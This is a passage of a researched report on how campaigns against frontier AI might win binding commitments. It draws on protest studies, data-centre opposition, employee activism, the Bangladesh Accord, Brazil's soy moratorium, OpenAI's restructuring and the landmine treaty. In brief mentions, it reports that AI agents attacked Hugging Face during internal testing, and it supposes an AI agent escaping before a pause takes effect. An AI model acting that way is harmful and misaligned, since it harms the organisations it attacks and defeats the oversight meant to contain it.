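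People who had read about the blood supported the moderate group slightly more. In the second experiment, on climate, support for the moderates rose from about 69 to 73 points out of 100. Both gains were small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Extreme tactics produced the effect, but extreme goals mostly did not. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues point out that reading about both groups within minutes makes the contrast sharper than it would be in ordinary life.

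*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) tests for the effect around a real protest. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to gain more sympathy for Friends of the Earth.

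They did not become more supportive of climate policies. The estimated effect was slightly negative, but too uncertain to show a backlash. A UN climate summit overlapped with the protest and may explain why the public as a whole became more supportive of climate policy that fortnight. People were not randomly assigned to hear about Just Stop Oil, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments provide.

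Other researchers found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that the more extreme a protest was, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes experiments by Clara Vandeweerdt in which participants who read a news story about a disruptive protest were 10 to 19 per cent more likely than those who did not to name climate change as a major issue. But those who read about activists blocking a Danish road to oppose new motorways became more favourable to new motorways.

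Peaceful protest can get less press coverage than disruption, even when far more people take part. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a climate march in London at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that Just Stop Oil's small disruptions still got more coverage that month. Much of the coverage was hostile, and the Daily Mail used the term "eco-zealots" in almost a third of its articles mentioning the group. In 2024 a court jailed five Just Stop Oil activists for four to five years.

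Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won its demand. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group made oil and gas licences a bigger political issue and did not turn the public against climate policy. They are less sure whether it damaged the wider movement or encouraged harsher policing.

### What carries over to existential risk

None of these studies examined a campaign about an existential risk. The Tea Party result probably carries over best, since future organisers can meet at a rally whatever its subject. But the Tea Party had a political party that wanted its votes and an election 19 months later. Concern about AI is spread across both American parties, and a frontier developer can train several new models in 19 months.

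AI campaigners probably have less to gain from disruption than climate campaigners did. The break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings have already brought them attention. They still need support for particular policies, and disruption seems to reduce that support. Social Change Lab suspects that a radical flank works best in a large movement, where the public can tell the groups apart. Few people could distinguish PauseAI, which protests legally, from StopAI, which has blockaded OpenAI's offices. When police arrested a man in April 2026 over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house, reporters soon found that he had posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to explain his connection to the group.

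A climate campaign that fails this year can try again and point to a new flood or heatwave. Campaigners against human extinction can't wait for the event to persuade people, so they depend on smaller incidents and on experts whom the public may not trust.

### The AI campaigns

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models until developers know how to make them safe. In an appeal for funds, PauseAI argues that other groups already have clear arguments and detailed policies, and that governments have not acted because no civic movement is pushing them. The Tea Party study gives this argument some support, although PauseAI benefits if donors believe it. ControlAI, based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and spends more of its effort briefing legislators individually.

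Both groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with more than 40 other organisations that seldom sign the same document. The others include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The declaration calls for a halt to superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. It also covers children, workers, privacy, monopoly power and legal liability.

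On 29 September 2026, the day companies signed the White House Accord, a coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). According to the text in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), governments should stop the development, financing and sale of these models, companies should stop work without waiting for governments to act, and investors should withhold money. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met: independent certification, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, legal liability for companies and executives, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict limits in critical sectors such as health and finance.

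Team Human's *#TeamHuman* makes a single demand, to "slow down AI" through international agreements. Its plan includes tracking AI chips and creating an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The campaign's leaders are YouTube creators whose channels have more than 300 million subscribers in total, though many people presumably subscribe to several. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human also asks for postcodes so that it can send signatures to each signer's representative, who has more reason to care about constituents' signatures than about a worldwide total.

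| Campaign | Main demand | Who could grant it | What it had won by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty pausing the most powerful training runs | Governments, above all the United States and China | No pause, but it organised the letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence and binding rules for powerful AI | Legislatures | Backing from more than 100 British parliamentarians, but no ban |
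| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Human control of AI, with many separate protections | Legislatures and companies | Unusually broad endorsements |
| September moratorium call | An immediate stop until five conditions are met | Governments, companies and investors | No moratorium |
| Team Human | A global slowdown | Governments acting together | A very large potential audience |
| Local data-centre groups | Rejection or redesign of a particular project | Councils, courts and utility regulators | Many delays and some cancellations |

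The national and global campaigns have mostly won statements of support. A minister who wants to act can point to these statements, but a parliamentarian who signs one gives up almost nothing. Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68 per cent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, however, only one in fourteen people who promised to sign a petition did so, so a legislator has reason to ask how many of that 68 per cent would change their vote over the issue.

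### Opposition to data centres

The people with the clearest record of stopping AI companies are residents near proposed data centres, who mostly worry about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland rather than extinction. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents mobilised in early 2024 after learning of a project that *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes as opaque. That October the town removed data centres from its zoning rules, and the developer lost its site.

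Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states. The figures include delays that might have had other causes too. Other industries have had similar trouble. The Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism* reports that about a quarter of the projects that environmental protesters targeted were delayed or cancelled.

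Unlike most AI campaigns, these groups each ask for one decision from a council whose members they can vote out, and they can cost the developer money every month by delaying a project. But their success reduces existential risk less than the dollar figures suggest. A developer can build in the next county or in another country with weaker oversight, and a blocked data centre might have served hospitals instead of training a dangerous model. If enough places refused, a shortage of sites could slow the whole industry, but it would not make any developer more careful.

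Safety campaigners could still learn from the residents' method, and perhaps bargain alongside them. As a condition of approving a very large data centre, a state could require the operator to report major training runs to a regulator. Residents might not care about that condition, though, and a developer that met it would still have to satisfy them about water and noise.

### Company staff as a movement

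Employees have leverage that outsiders lack, because a company needs them to build its product. In March 2018, journalists reported that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding that Google withdraw, and several resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

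Only about one in twenty of the company's employees signed, but they included engineers whom rivals were eager to hire. The contract was also small by Google's standards, so the company lost little money by granting the demand. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

Google employees won a pledge on weapons by protesting in 2018, but no contract or law backed it, so management could change it alone. The company removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years later. Hassabis and a colleague explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Employees had less power by then. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. In April 2026 hundreds of employees asked the company to refuse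 classified military work, but it reportedly signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees can have when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees said they would move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees had a specific demand, a board that could grant it, and a believable threat. But the board they defeated had the job of putting the company's mission ahead of its investors, so organised staff will not necessarily push for caution.

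Staff at rival AI companies have also made a joint request, but without a threat. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July with signatures from more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It did not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later.

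John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. This could build some of the trust that an assurance game requires. But when executives and staff sign the same letter to a government, the staff put no pressure on the executives. The staff who signed did not say what they would do if the government refused or if their own employer raced ahead.

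A stronger version would commit researchers to stop working on any model that failed an outside test, once enough people at rival companies had made the same promise. This threat may not work for long, because a company that can replace its researchers with AI has much less to fear from a walkout. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already reported in June that Claude was writing most of the code the company added to its own software.

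### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. AI companies and investors had complained that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow. The Senate version, which Ted Cruz of Texas championed, tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

The opposition included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators. Unions, child-safety groups, musicians and AI-safety organisations joined them. They wanted different laws, and some wanted hardly any, but they all wanted the clause removed. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it after criticism from the coalition. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

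Fewer senators cared than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew, the ban was likely to fail, so its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. The result is still the clearest national victory campaigners for AI regulation have won in the United States. Governors and attorneys general probably contributed more to it than street protest did, because they were defending their own powers and senators needed their goodwill.

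Supporters of the ban soon tried other routes. Republican leaders in the House considered adding one to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in early December 2025. In an executive order, President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. Defending the states' powers therefore takes a coalition that can last for years, which is harder than winning one vote.

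### Industry money in elections

Companies and investors can also make it politically risky for a politician to refuse them. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes heavy regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state safety law for frontier AI developers. Meta set up separate committees for state elections.

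A committee can deter legislators without defeating many candidates. A legislator who thinks sponsoring a safety bill carries even a one-in-five chance of a $10 million campaign against them may decide not to sponsor it. Advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at the software company Palantir, which suggests the committee didn't expect voters to dislike his AI law.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation helps campaigners match their opponents' spending, but it also lets critics say that one developer is paying for rules that would burden its rivals. A movement that accepts such money would find it hard to organise against the donor. Local groups with regular meetings and volunteers cost much less, and the Tea Party's local groups influenced votes.

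### Broad coalitions and blurred demands

Critics of broad coalitions argue that each new member adds a grievance, until nobody can tell what would satisfy the group. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, mentions surveillance, addicted children, propaganda, energy and healthcare bills, war, and the replacement of humanity. A government could pass a child-safety law, tell the signatories it had listened, and do nothing about the training of dangerous models.

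Wording that suits everybody can also hide disagreement about the main point. A 2025 statement by prominent scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it was safe and had public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. A legislator who wanted to grant the request would have to decide which reading to put into law. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is more specific about timing, with a deadline of the end of 2026, but it leaves governments to decide the red lines.

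Narrow campaigns, however, leave out people whose help they need. When AI-safety advocates published open letters in 2023 about a pause and the risk of extinction, many researchers in AI ethics objected. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that nearly all the critics thought the letters neglected harms that AI was already causing. That division has narrowed. The September 2026 moratorium call mentions extinction alongside fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) shows how a digital-rights group can accept the companies' warnings without trusting their proposals.

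The Senate vote suggests that very different groups can form a coalition if they share one demand. Team Human's supporters all ask for a slowdown, but they sign for different reasons. One creator cites the Hugging Face attack, another the environment and a third misinformation. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s drew in churches, unions and town councils with a similarly short request.

Blocking a clause is easier than writing a law, however. The senators only had to delete some text, and the coalition's members never had to agree on what should replace it. A slowdown requires decisions about which models it covers, who checks them and when it ends, and unions, churches and safety researchers may disagree about each of these. They would do better to agree on answers before a government makes an offer, and to choose a few people with the authority to accept one. If a government agreed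 to three of the five conditions in the September call, it is unclear who could decide on behalf of all the signatories whether that was enough.

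## Contracts between campaigners and companies

Google's staff had no contract to enforce when the company dropped its weapons pledge. Movements can get binding contracts without new laws if they find a company with a reason to sign, but the company doing the damage often has no such reason.

Campaigners can put pressure on a company through others it depends on. Shoppers in London can't directly boycott a clothing factory in Dhaka that sells nothing under its own name, but they can boycott the brand that buys its shirts, and the factory needs the brand's orders. Campaigners have also worked through restaurants, lenders and, in OpenAI's case, state officials whose consent the company needed.

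### The Bangladesh Accord, clause by clause

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for Western brands. Auditors from a brand-backed scheme had visited factories in the building, but their job did not include checking its structure. Unions had already drafted a binding safety agreement, but only two companies had signed it. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of companies signed a new version, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), which set up a five-year programme. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

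The brands signed the contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. Labour-rights groups such as the Clean Clothes Campaign signed only as witnesses, so unlike the unions they could not enforce it. Brands and unions held equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the ILO.

The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, a factory or a union. The inspector's engineers checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire exits, and set deadlines for the repairs. They had to publish each report within six weeks, along with any repair plan. If they found an immediate danger, they had to tell the owner, the workers' representatives and the brands at once. Anyone could look up a factory and see which repairs were late.

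Another clause required each brand to agree commercial terms that made repairs affordable for factory owners, who faced large repair bills while brands were pressing them for lower prices. A brand could pay more for clothes, lend money or pay for the repairs directly. It also had to stop buying from any factory that still refused to make repairs after warnings. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year for the inspection programme, depending on how much it bought.

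If a union thought a brand was breaking the agreement, the steering committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The unions did not have to rely on courts in Bangladesh, where factory owners had a lot of influence.

By 2021 the engineers had made about 38,000 inspections, and factories had corrected more than 120,000 hazards. Nearly 200 factories had lost the signatory brands' business. These figures don't measure how many lives were saved, and the inspections had gaps. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, killing 13 people. The Accord's engineers did not yet inspect boilers.

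### What the unions won in arbitration

IndustriALL and UNI used the Bangladesh Accord's arbitration clause against two brands in 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the dispute was over whether the brands had made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had agreed terms that let the suppliers pay for them. The brands argued that the tribunal should not hear the claims. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the tribunal rejected this argument but kept the brands' names secret.

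Both brands settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work, according to IndustriALL. The repair money came to at most about $13,000 a factory, while strengthening a building could cost hundreds of thousands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal closed both cases in July 2018.

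The promise had some force, since two companies paid to settle the claims. But no tribunal ever decided how much a brand must pay to make repairs affordable, and secrecy protected the brands from embarrassment. The unions also had free help from the law firm Covington & Burling, as IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledges. A poorer movement with the same right might have been unable to use it.

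### The successor agreements

When the first Accord expired in 2018, many of the brands signed another. The second Accord kept the binding terms, inspections and published reports, and provided for a national body to take over eventually (Bangladesh Accord, 2020). Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted a quick handover, and a court had ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close. In 2020 a new council took over the inspections, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions.

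The unions had lost some control over the inspectors, but in 2021 they negotiated an International Accord that kept the brands' promises enforceable. More than 175 companies signed in its first year, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The agreement expanded to Pakistan, and brands and unions renewed it in 2023. In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that it had a record 300 signatories, which bought from over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers.

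A contract binds only the brands that sign it, so campaigners have to recruit brands again each time one expires. IndustriALL complained that Hugo Boss and LPP were among four buyers that did not intend to sign the latest Pakistan agreement.

### A randomised trial of buyers' pressure

Factories were not randomly assigned to the Accord, so it is hard to separate its effect from everything else that changed after Rana Plaza. *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, by the economist Laura Boudreau, provides better evidence on a related scheme. Boudreau worked with 29 multinational clothing buyers to test whether they could make factories obey an existing law that required safety committees of workers and managers. Many factories had not set up these committees properly.

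Boudreau (2024) had buyers enforce the law in 41 factories chosen at random from 84. These factories complied more fully than the others and did better on indicators of safety, and Boudreau found no reduction in wages, jobs or productivity. But badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Buyers can apparently make competent suppliers do what they had neglected, but enforcement does not give bad managers the skills to comply.

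The buyers in the trial belonged to the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group including Walmart and Target, according to Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety*. Companies had set up the Alliance as an alternative to the Accord, and unions were not parties to it. The trial is therefore evidence that pressure from buyers works, at least for committees, but it didn't test whether a union's right to sue makes buyers keep up the pressure for longer.

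### Brazil's soy moratorium

Brazil's soy traders made a much less binding promise than the Accord, and it worked very well for almost two decades. In April 2006 Greenpeace activists dressed as chickens turned up at McDonald's restaurants in England. Greenpeace had linked soy grown on cleared Amazon land to the American trader Cargill and to European chicken feed. A campaigner explained in the Mail & Guardian that if the big retailers refused chicken raised on this soy, the traders would have to buy elsewhere.

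According to Greenpeace, McDonald's agreed to help and, with other European buyers, began to press its suppliers. On 24 July 2006 the traders' two associations announced that their members would not buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. According to Trellis' *Greenpeace, McDonald's and power collaboration*, which tells the story from McDonald's side, this was less than four months after the campaign began. PROFOR's *Soybeans Case Study* (2018) attributes the support of Amaggi, a large Brazilian trader, to a loan from the International Finance Corporation.

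A working group of traders, NGOs and government agencies ran the checks. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's maps of deforestation. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch) reports that the group investigated clearings larger than 25 hectares and used the public land registry and field visits to identify the farms responsible. Farms that broke the rule went on a list, and traders had to check it before buying. The traders originally refused soy from land cleared after July 2006, and later moved the date to July 2008 to match Brazil's Forest Code.

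In the two years before the pledge, nearly 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1 per cent, even though the total soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015, *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*). Farmers had planted on old pasture instead. But the pledge covered only the part of a farm where soy grew. At least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso, the main soy state, had cleared forest illegally, and the traders had excluded only 115.

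The government was also cracking down on clearing, so those figures don't show how much forest the pledge saved. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) separated the two effects by combining three comparisons: years before and after 2006, land that suits soy and land that doesn't, and the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the pledge did not apply. After 2006, annual clearing on land suited to soy fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on other land in the Amazon. The Cerrado had a similar relative fall of 0.42 points, which the pledge presumably did not cause. After allowing for this, the paper estimates that the pledge reduced annual clearing by 0.66 points, give or take 0.32.

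Over ten years, that meant about 18,000 square kilometres of forest still standing, or 35 per cent less clearing on this land than there would otherwise have been. The margin of error is 9,000 square kilometres, so the true figure could be half as large. The researchers found no sign that farmers had moved their clearing to nearby areas, though they could not rule out effects farther away.

The pledge also depended on the maps and land registry that the government had already built, which made cheating visible. Annual clearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points where farms were both in the registry and monitored by the working group, but the pledge had no measurable effect where farms were neither registered nor monitored.

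### How the moratorium came apart

Soy farmers had always objected that the moratorium was stricter than the law, which lets an Amazon landowner clear up to 20 per cent of a property. Mato Grosso and three other states passed laws denying tax breaks to companies that set environmental standards stricter than the law requires. In August 2025 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened an investigation into 30 traders and two associations, saying the moratorium might amount to a purchasing cartel, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Probes Soy Traders as Amazon Pact Raises Cartel Worry* (2025).

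CADE ordered the companies to stop collecting and sharing sensitive information about soy prices, volumes and origin from 1 January 2026. A Supreme Court judge put the competition case on hold, but the traders still left the moratorium that January. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* calls Mato Grosso's tax change, which took effect on 1 January, a key factor. By July no company remained on the moratorium's list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

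On 12 August 2026 the full Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the state tax laws were constitutional. Traders may therefore promise to protect the forest, but states may charge them more tax for doing so. CADE closed its case within days (MLex, *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The traders' association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026).

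The moratorium's design was partly to blame. Traders could leave without paying anybody, and campaigners could not take them to arbitration. Farmers who gave up a legal right to clear land got nothing in return, whereas the Accord made buyers help factories pay for the changes it required. The traders also ran the monitoring together, which made it easier to accuse them of acting as a cartel. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a successor could use an independent monitor or a government list of compliant farms.

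Better drafting would not have stopped the state tax laws, though, because they penalise any standard stricter than the law requires, however a company adopts it. Paying farmers might not have ended the opposition either. Rausch and colleagues estimate that soy farms in the Amazon contain only about 60,000 hectares of forest that could still be legally cleared, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of their soy area. They found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received, and think that people hoping to profit from opening up new land drove at least part of the opposition. WWF, which helped to run the moratorium, funded their research, but the estimates are consistent with how easily soy expanded under the moratorium.

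A binding contract might still have kept some traders in the moratorium. Staying meant losing a tax break, but leaving could have led to a damages claim from their European customers, which would have made the decision harder than the risk of bad publicity did. Rausch and colleagues expect the moratorium's end to cause 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years, with a margin of error of nearly half that.

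### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a business under the charity's control. In December 2024 it proposed ending that control and turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. OpenAI needed to settle the matter soon because SoftBank could cut its planned $30 billion investment by $10 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

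EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, petitioned the state's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's charity. It mainly wanted the money to go to independent charities serving the public. Former OpenAI employees and AI scientists wrote separately to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to keep the charity in control of the company because of the dangers of very capable AI. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked with both attorneys general.

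The two attorneys general let a revised version go ahead in October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth around $130 billion, and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only the company's mission, not the interests of shareholders, on safety and security issues. The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, including halting the release of a model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director. The company must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

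Only the two attorneys general can enforce their agreements with OpenAI. The nonprofits in the coalition are not parties, so if the safety committee approved a reckless release, they could complain to the attorneys general but probably could not sue. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation sue directors who ignore its public purpose, but in practice only large investors and the Foundation hold that much.

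The Foundation is not very independent of the company. When the deal closed, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not, including the safety committee's chair. They do not specify a level of danger at which the committee must act. The committee's strongest stated power is to halt a release, but that would not prevent harm during internal testing, which is when agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee can also demand safeguards during development, if it learns of the problem in time.

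These conditions are still stronger than the White House Accord, because officials with legal powers can hold OpenAI to them. Campaigners could get them only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted something from these officials. No charity controls Google, Meta or xAI. Attorneys general are also elected, and a later one may have little interest in AI.

### Reaching developers through their suppliers

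McDonald's had to worry about what parents thought. Frontier developers are less exposed to consumer pressure, since much of their revenue comes from other businesses, and a customer who cancels ChatGPT over safety will probably move to a rival that is also racing. Makers of nuclear weapons sell only to governments. The Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to sell its shares in such companies, but other investors could buy them, and the governments' orders continued.

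Developers do depend on a fairly small number of suppliers, some of which could write safety conditions into their contracts.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Computing power for training | Many own part of a developer or build their own models, and some developers have their own data centres |
| Chip maker | New chips and technical support | Developers keep the chips they already have, and the maker loses sales |
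| Insurer | Cover for claims and damage | A rich developer can go without |
| Lender | Money for data centres | Another lender may offer it without conditions |

Cloud contracts, which Alaga and Schuett suggested as a way to enforce a pause, could address the hazard most directly. The contract might require the cloud company to suspend any training run above a certain size when a named evaluator reports a failed test. A safety organisation would also have to sign the contract, as in the Accord, so that it could act if the cloud company did not enforce it. Each cloud company would need to adopt the clause separately to stay within competition law.

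The remedy would have to come before the harm. The unions waited more than a year for their settlements. Emergency arbitrators at the International Chamber of Commerce normally have 15 days to issue an order, which is faster but still slow if an AI agent has already escaped. An automatic suspension, with the dispute settled afterwards, would suit this danger better than damages.

Chips are harder for a developer to replace. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A sales contract could require the buyer to report where its chips are and give an evaluator access to large training runs. But Nvidia has invested in several of its biggest customers and has little reason to impose terms they would dislike. Google designs its own chips, so a clause in Nvidia's contracts would mostly slow Google's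 rivals.

Insurers gave nuclear operators a reason to care about their inspection ratings, but they would have less influence on the risk of an AI catastrophe because their policies limit what they pay. OpenAI reportedly had cover of about $300 million for AI risks in 2025. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and better safeguards would cut its yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The safeguards would save the public an expected $5 billion a year but the insurer only $1.5 million, so it could not offer a discount much larger than that. Insurance seems more useful against smaller, more frequent accidents that might give early warning. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which would remove their influence.

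Lenders may have more at stake, since they can lose an entire data-centre loan if a regulator closes the site. They could make outside evaluation a condition of the loan, much as the International Finance Corporation does with environmental safeguards. This would work best on developers that borrow heavily and worst on Google, which can pay for much of its construction from profits.

Campaigners still have to give a supplier a reason to sign. With cloud companies, the best opportunity probably comes when the company needs a permit to build a data centre. American developers already sign community benefits agreements, contracts in which local groups drop their opposition to a project in return for enforceable promises. In 2001 the developers of a sports and entertainment district in Los Angeles promised a coalition of neighbourhood groups and unions local jobs, parks and affordable housing.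 A coalition could ask the developer of a very large data centre for cheaper electricity and, in the same contract, for an outside evaluator with the right to suspend dangerous training runs there.

Gene synthesis may suit the Accord's method better than AI does. Universities and drug companies buy a lot of made-to-order DNA, and they have reputations to protect. They could promise a scientists' union or a biosecurity charity that they will buy only from suppliers that screen every order, accept surprise test orders and publish the results. They would also have to pay enough to cover the screening. A supplier that refused would lose these customers, though it could still sell to the buyers who worry biosecurity experts most.

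## How campaigns win treaties, and whom those treaties bind

Consumers can't boycott military suppliers as they can clothing companies, because those suppliers sell to governments. Campaigners against weapons have therefore tried to bind governments by treaty. They won treaties banning landmines in 1997, cluster bombs in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. Most of the strongest military powers have joined none of the three.

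### How the landmine campaign worked

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or touches it, and it can stay dangerous for decades after the army has left. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and groups that fitted survivors with artificial limbs, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Diplomats had treated mines as a technical matter of fuses and minefield maps. The campaign talked instead about farmers and children who had lost their legs, and brought survivors to meetings to speak.

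Survivors could show what mines did to people, but it took military experts to answer generals who said that armies needed mines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of past wars, which serving and retired officers had reviewed. It found little evidence that mines had decided any of those wars. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

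Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only to make mines easier to detect and to limit how long some kinds stayed active. Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

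Austria wrote the first draft and Norway hosted the final negotiation, where a two-thirds vote could settle any dispute. The campaign had a seat at the negotiation. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, failed to get it and withdrew. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty. It needed 40 ratifications to take effect, which it did in March 1999.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so the least willing government sets the terms. When the campaign left the CCW, the willing governments could set the terms themselves, but the others no longer had any reason to take part.

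### What the ban achieved

The Mine Ban Treaty requires members to stop using and making antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years, and clear their land within ten, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the treaty had 166 members in late 2025, and that 94 of them had destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once made these weapons. The Monitor now lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 mines in 2025.

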